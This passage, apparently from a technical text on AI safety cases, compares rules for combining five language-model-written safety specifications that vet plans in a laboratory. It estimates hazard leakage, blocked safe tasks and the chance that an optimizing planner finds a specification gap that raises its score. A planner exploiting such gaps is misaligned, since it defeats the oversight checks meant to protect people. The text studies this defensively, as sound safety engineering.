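Checks for copying are worthwhile even when the authors are language models. In the pairing where Maji found a program that called the other model's formula, removing that one case lowered the agreement rate from 14.3% to 13.2%. But authors who never copied can still fail together, as the N-version programs did, so evidence about how they worked can't alone justify multiplying their error rates. The organisers also have to show that joint misses on planted hazards are about as rare as independence predicts, and even then they should claim no more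 than their sample supports.

A safety case can instead report the joint results. If the counts match the mixed column of the planted-hazard table, conjunction stopped 93 of 100 hazards. This supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that conjunction lets through at most about 13% of similar hazards. The case should state where the hazards came from, which world model was used, and how much search the draft withstood.

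Comparing how often the planted safe tasks and hazards receive unanimous approval can also show how strongly unanimous approval indicates safety. But that comparison applies only to plans that were not selected for their score. The safety case for the plan that an optimizer scores highest has to rely on the simulated search.

### Choosing a rule for the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory's organisers test five specifications on 100 planted hazards and 100 planted safe tasks, and get results like those of the mixed example. Using difference queries, they find that six of the eight safe tasks with a single objector involve pouring, which only Author 2 forbids. He agrees to allow it under the fume hood, and someone who didn't help write the specifications checks the change. The last column of the table shows the safe tasks that each rule still blocks.

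| Rule | Hazards let through | Safe tasks blocked at first | Safe tasks blocked after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (5 of 5) | 7 | 19 | 13 |
| 4 of 5 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 19 | 10 | 10 |

After the repair, conjunction stops four more hazards for every extra task it blocks, compared with either the four-of-five rule or the majority rule. If one plan in a hundred is hazardous, conjunction has the lower expected loss once an accident is about 25 times as bad as a blocked task, as a laboratory fire easily is. All three rules block ten of the tasks, so the organisers also have to ask the authors about the clauses that block them.

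Capture–recapture and the simulated search help predict how likely a planner is to find a gap that would raise its score. If there are an estimated 50 hazards and the search suggests that one in ten would do so, the earlier gap formula gives a 30% chance of at least one such gap under conjunction and 62% under the majority rule. These figures apply before anyone closes the gaps that testing found. Both are probably too low, because capture–recapture tends to underestimate the number of hazards and planted hazards tend to be easy to catch.

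The organisers should therefore choose conjunction for this laboratory. They should not start the system yet, because a 30% chance of a profitable gap is far too high. They first have to add clauses for the seven hazards that every author missed, confirm that the laboratory can still do its work, and repeat the simulated search with hazards they have not used before.

Different counts could have led to another choice. Suppose the planted hazards had matched the equal-difficulty column and mistaken objections had been just as scattered. Requiring approval from four of the five specifications would then have blocked far fewer safe tasks than requiring all five, while letting through fewer than one hazard in 100. That rule would have been reasonable if the mistaken objections also had no common clause to repair, the planner had limited search, and its accidents could be no worse than a broken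 flask.
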